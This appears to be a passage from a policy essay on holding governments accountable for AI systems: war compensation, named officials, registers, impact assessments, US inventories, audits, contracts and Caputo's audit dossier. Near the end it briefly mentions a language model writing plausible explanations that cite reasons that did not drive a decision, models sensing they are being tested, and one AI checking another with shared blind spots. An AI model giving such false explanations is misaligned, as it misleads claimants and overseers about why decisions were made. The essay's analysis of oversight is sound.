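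No forum can enforce the United States' responsibility for civilian deaths caused by its military. Iran took the USS *Vincennes*'s 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner to the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The United States withdrew from that treaty after a dispute in 2018, and has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since the 1980s. The Security Council cannot act over an American veto. American courts will usually treat a military attack as a political question, and the statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat or from harm suffered abroad.

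The *Vincennes* case did lead to compensation, but it took nearly eight years and a settlement between the United States and Iran. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants to make such payments mandatory. In *War Torts* (2016), she proposed holding states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no one acted with criminal intent. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, whether or not the attack was lawful.

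It is better to make a state pay for civilian deaths whether or not AI contributed to them. If a state had to pay only when AI contributed, it would have a reason to deny that AI was involved, and victims' families would have to prove the involvement with logs they could not get. Under the wider rule, the families in Minab would have to show only that an American missile had killed their relatives, which they could already do.

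Compensation alone would probably do little to make generals slow down. The 1996 settlement provided $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, compensation for 123 children and 34 adults would total about $28.7 million, assuming all the adults were earning. That is roughly one part in 40,000 of the $1.15 trillion in the latest proposed defence authorisation, or one part in 20,000 if the sum were doubled for inflation.

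Payment without proof of fault could make it easier to avoid explaining what went wrong. A government might pay quickly, express regret and stop investigating, while the same database entry and software produced another target. Bovens's definition of accountability requires the state to inform others and answer questions before it faces consequences, but here it could pay without doing either. Crootof's scheme therefore works best as compensation for victims. To serve democratic control as well, it would have to require governments to publish the cause of each serious error within a fixed time, with redactions if necessary. No such scheme exists for war, and the states most likely to have to pay would first have to agree to it.

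### One named official for each system

Another proposal is to name one official in advance who must answer for each system. That official would accept the task of knowing about the system's weaknesses and correcting them, so investigators would not have to search through hundreds of contributors after a disaster to find the right person. Thompson moved towards this idea in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), where he put more weight on responsibility for designing an organisation and fixing its faults before they cause harm. The summer version of the House defence bill took a similar approach to each use of force. Since 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence has told its main branches to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

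British banking provides some evidence that the method can work. Under rules introduced in 2016, banks must assign important responsibilities to named senior managers, who can face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly managed the supplier in charge of the move. He had not written the faulty software, but the regulator could ask what he had done to check that the supplier was ready, and it did not need to prove that he had meant harm.

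A single case is weak evidence. A bank's regulator is also independent of the bank, whereas a named official inside the Pentagon would answer to the superiors who wanted the system. The official could also become a higher-ranking crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions by a secretary who had cut the testing budget. To deserve the blame, the official would need the power to suspend the system, money to test it, and the right to record objections where Congress could see them.

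Minab also shows how easily such an appointment could miss the problem. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the database, another office ran Maven, CENTCOM approved the targets, and the secretary controlled staffing. An official responsible only for Maven could truthfully say that the software had repeated what the database contained. The named person would have to answer for every step from the stored record to the strike, so it should probably be the head of the command that fights the war. That commander could, for instance, be required to sign a rule limiting how old a record may be before somebody must check it against a new image. An inquiry could then examine whether there was a limit, whether the commander had enforced it and who had approved any exception, without having to explain how the model works.

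## Do registers, impact assessments and audits restore control?

A commander who signs a limit on the age of target records leaves evidence for a later inquiry. Governments have tried to produce similar evidence for AI systems more widely by publishing lists of systems, assessing risks before use, commissioning audits, and writing rights to data and tests into purchase contracts. The lists have mostly described systems without changing them. The clearest cases of a government withdrawing a system followed an outside audit, a trial on real cases, or a deadline by which agencies had to meet a standard or stop using the system.

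These instruments serve different steps of accountability, and none of them imposes consequences by itself.

| Instrument | What it produces | Step it mainly serves | Defence and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register or inventory | A public description of each system | Informing the forum | Usually exempt or incomplete |
| Impact assessment | Officials' answers about risks before use | Informing, and control in advance | Often exempt |
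| Independent audit | Findings from outside the team that runs the system | Questioning | Possible if auditors have clearances |
| Purchase terms | Rights to data, logs and tests | Questioning, by securing the evidence | Possible, but often missing |

### Registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses. It can help the fire-alarm oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz describe. For example, a claimant's lawyer who finds a fraud-scoring system in the register knows to ask about it.

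Few countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared 135 countries using data from November 2023 to September 2025 and found that fewer than one in five had such a requirement. The index measures national rules and institutions, so it does not show how complete any country's disclosures are.

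Canada's register is long but leaves out a lot. Das and colleagues coded all 409 entries for what they revealed about the software, the office using it and the judgement of its staff. Only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear. About a quarter of the entries do not specify data practices. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and many do not indicate that the output could be wrong.

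SSAName3, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed, yet its entry gives almost no information about how officers review its flags. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, is not listed under that name. Das and colleagues studied only the descriptions, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it, but a citizen who reads the register cannot tell which ones do.

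*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) traced one Dutch register entry back to the documents behind it. The entry describes Avola, which applies hand-written rules to help a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. It covers the data, the relevant laws and the complaints procedure, but its only information on risk is that the city had completed a data-protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. City staff let the researchers read the rights assessment. The city had answered a question about error measures by writing that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

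An ombudsman looking into a complaint would have found no figure there to question, because the city had not counted the errors. The system's complexity was not to blame, since Avola's rules are readable. The study had only eight participants and covered one tool, but Rotterdam's auditors reached a related conclusion, that it was unclear whom their own city's register was meant to inform.

Registers may do more good inside government than outside it. De Troya and colleagues cite research in which having to fill in a register led organisations to review their systems and the risks. This works only if officials fill it in. The British government made its register compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records.

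### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a set of questions that officials answer before they use a system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, turns the answers into a score:

1. Officials answer questions about risk, such as whom the system affects and whether they could reverse any harm. The answers earn points.
2. They answer further questions about precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality.
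3. If the precautions earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the risk score falls by 15 per cent.
4. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

Higher levels bring stricter duties. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision.

Suppose the fraud model in the housing case scores 56 per cent of the possible risk points, which puts it at level three. If the agency also reports enough precautions, the score falls to 56 × 0.85 = 47.6 per cent. That is level two, where the software may make decisions without a human. Because the agency supplies the answers, a few generous answers about precautions can remove the requirement for a human decision.

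Unlike a register entry, the Canadian assessment can change what an agency must do. But the public can seldom check the agency's answers. Das and colleagues cite a study that found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4 per cent), although the directive may not have covered all of them.

In the Dutch fundamental rights assessment, officials discuss the system's purpose, its data and design, and how staff will use the output. They then identify the rights it affects and ask whether interfering with them is justified. The assessment produces no score, and De Troya and colleagues describe it as a tool for reflection inside an organisation rather than a strict compliance check for outside auditors. The European Union's AI Act will require a rights assessment for many high-risk public-sector systems from December 2027.

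Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, adjusted it to reduce bias and tried it on real applications in 2023. The model still treated some groups worse than others and did no better than the caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. A written assessment could have identified the risk of bias, but the city needed the trial to find out that its correction had failed.

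### The American inventory and its deadline

US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year, including systems they buy. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that about half were in operation or being piloted. The list also includes planned uses, so critics can object before a system is in use. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used the list to question plans to hand sensitive government functions to AI.

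The list is a poor guide to how fast AI use is growing. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to report research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In 2023 GAO also found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, and in May 2026 it reported that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its AI uses.

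The inventory has more force than most registers because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, attached conditions to it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them for harm, train staff and offer people an appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

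Some agencies did stop using certain AI systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, leaving 90 in operation. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. These cases are the best evidence that an inventory can change what agencies do, although neither department explained publicly what was wrong with the systems.

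The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since Energy's two uses were office assistants. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review. When FedScoop checked in April, the departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updates. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by photographing them.

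Agencies can easily relabel a system as not "high-impact", because the definition covers only AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The housing agency could argue that its caseworker decides and the score merely informs her, even though office guidance ties her decision to it. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, about one for every four that they accepted as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

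Retired systems can also soon disappear from the inventory. They make up about 9 per cent of the entries for 2025, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list a retired use in only one further inventory. A person who discovers three years later that software had scored her claim may have to search old inventories to find the system.

### Independent audits

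An auditor from outside the team that runs a system can compare what officials have written about it with how it behaves. In 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised an algorithm that the city used to choose welfare recipients for investigation, warning that it could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city suspended the algorithm that year. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

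These auditors had a legal right to see files and could publish their findings, which gave elected politicians a reason to act. The auditors could not order anyone to switch a system off, so an audit works best when a council or parliament will ask what the agency has done about the findings. The audit also has to examine the system itself, since an auditor who checked only that an assessment existed would have passed Avola.

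### What the purchase contract has to secure

An auditor can test a system only if the agency has the right to allow it. GAO's 2026 review of AI purchases examined 13 systems and 44 contracts and agreements at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. The sample does not represent the whole government, but it shows how agencies lose this kind of control when they buy AI systems.

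The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that estimates damage to buildings from aerial images. It had not secured certain data rights, so it could not share the results with state and federal partners. Its staff found that the model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not record that they had, so another office using the same contract would not have known about the problem. To save time, FEMA also used an existing contract to buy a tool for drafting disaster plans, but the contract's terms did not allow it to require testing after the purchase.

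Maven began in the same way. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly, and later could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Officials have since added measures of model performance to the requirements for new contracts. These purchase terms changed how the government controls the system, but they came years after the first contracts.

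Federal guidance now directs agencies to settle data rights and testing in the contract. It also recommends that independent evaluators use realistic test data that the vendor cannot see. This would address two weaknesses of ordinary testing, because the vendor could not train its model on the test data and the model would have fewer clues that it was being tested. A contract for the housing agency's fraud model could also include a right to keep each version, require a log of every score and leave the adviser free to publish error rates.

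Agencies retired three of the 13 systems. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve enough on existing methods to justify the cost. GAO does not say why FEMA retired the other two, so these cases do not show that oversight stopped them.

### Exemptions for defence and intelligence

Most of these instruments exclude national security. The American inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's minimum practices do not apply to AI in national security systems. Canada's directive excluded such systems when the government issued it, although the Canadian register lists some tools from the Department of National Defence.

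The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act can apply when a police force uses an army's image-recognition software for ordinary crime. When the Act does apply, public bodies must register high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a section of the EU's database that is open to regulators but not to citizens.

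Audits and purchase terms can cover more, because neither has to be public. GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose the four Pentagon systems it audited. It could then publish what was wrong with Maven's early contracts without revealing how well the software finds targets.

### Caputo's audit file

Registers, impact assessments and audits have so far mostly given overseers more to read. The records that agencies must keep for their reviewers have also become long and hard to read. A recent American rule on soot, which changed one number, took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and had a 200-page preamble. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that AI could make such material much less work to read.

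Caputo would let a congressional aide question such a record in ordinary language, asking, for example, which assumptions drive the cost estimate and how the result would change if the agency valued future harms differently. Software could write to a benefits claimant explaining which evidence was missing from her file, at far less cost than if an official wrote the letter. It could also group public comments by the objections they raise, so that an agency could answer each objection once.

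Agencies that use AI would owe something in return. For each significant system, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", an audit file that would become part of the official record. It would contain:

- the system's purpose, and whether it advises or decides
- the source of its data and any known gaps
- its error rates, including those for different groups
- the results of attempts to make it fail
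- the plan for monitoring it in use
- the explanations it can produce, and their limits
- a log of every change to the system
- the officials responsible for it
- the agency's audit rights, and anything the vendor refuses to disclose

An update that substantially changed who wins or loses would require public notice. If an agency kept a proper file and had an independent body verify it, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

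In the housing case, the file could show the tribunal that the model is often wrong about people who move house. That might be enough to set the score aside, even though the file would not explain why the woman scored 87. The flaws in Idaho's budget tool, which claimants discovered only through a lawsuit, would have been clear from the start, because the state would have had to record that it had discarded most of its data and never measured how often the budgets were too low.

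The presumption in the agency's favour is harder to defend. Once a system has passed its audit, the burden of proof moves to the claimant, who has only one file and cannot run the model. An audit can also miss a serious error rate in a small group. The presumption would be fairer if it applied only to groups that the auditors had tested in sufficient numbers.

Caputo says the plan works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He accepts that if audits become more expensive at the same rate, the file is just another layer of paperwork. The evidence is not yet encouraging. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble finding experts and choosing test methods, and officials at the government's standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. Auditors will save little if they must design new tests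 for each system.

American administrative law also limits the plan's reach. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from its public comment rules and does not let courts review military authority exercised in the field in wartime. The file could help a court review a benefits model, but not a choice of target.

### Depending on a second black box

An aide who uses a language model to read an agency's records relies on another system she does not understand, perhaps from the company that supplied the agency's own. The problem is less serious if she can check the answer. For example, if the tool reports that the cost estimate on page 140 assumes no population growth, she can turn to that page. Explanations seem to help human reviewers under the same condition.

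Omissions are harder to catch, because an answer contains no citation to a document the tool overlooked. The Dutch inquiry into childcare benefits depended partly on a single internal memo. A search tool might have found it years earlier, or left it out of a confidently worded summary. Overseers can measure this risk by adding 50 memos with known contents to an old archive and counting how many the tool finds. No tool can find a memo the agency has withheld, and Caputo accepts that AI cannot make legislators want to look.

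The claimant's letter raises a different problem. If the agency refused her under written criteria, a language model can compare her file with the criteria, and an official can check the result. If a neural network produced the score, the language model has no better access to the reason than the caseworker does. It may write a fluent explanation citing reasons that did not drive the decision. Caputo recognises this danger and would test each explanation against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

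Caputo also suggests that one AI system could check every decision that another makes. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. A checker that catches 90 per cent of errors would leave 20. But if both models learned from similar records and share a blind spot that accounts for 100 of the errors, the checker would catch only 90 of the other 100. That would leave 110 wrongful refusals in a system that appeared to have been fixed.

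People can detect this without understanding either model. If they randomly pick 300 of the refusals the checker approved and decide each one again from the full file, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missed error. Buying the checker from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but they will need the sample to find out by how much.

The method requires someone who can establish the right answer. Experienced caseworkers can do that for most questions of entitlement, but less easily for predictions of fraud. For military targeting, analysts could recheck a random sample of proposed targets against fresh intelligence before seeing the software's assessment. The Pentagon could give the error count to its inspector general and the defence committees without revealing any targets to the public.
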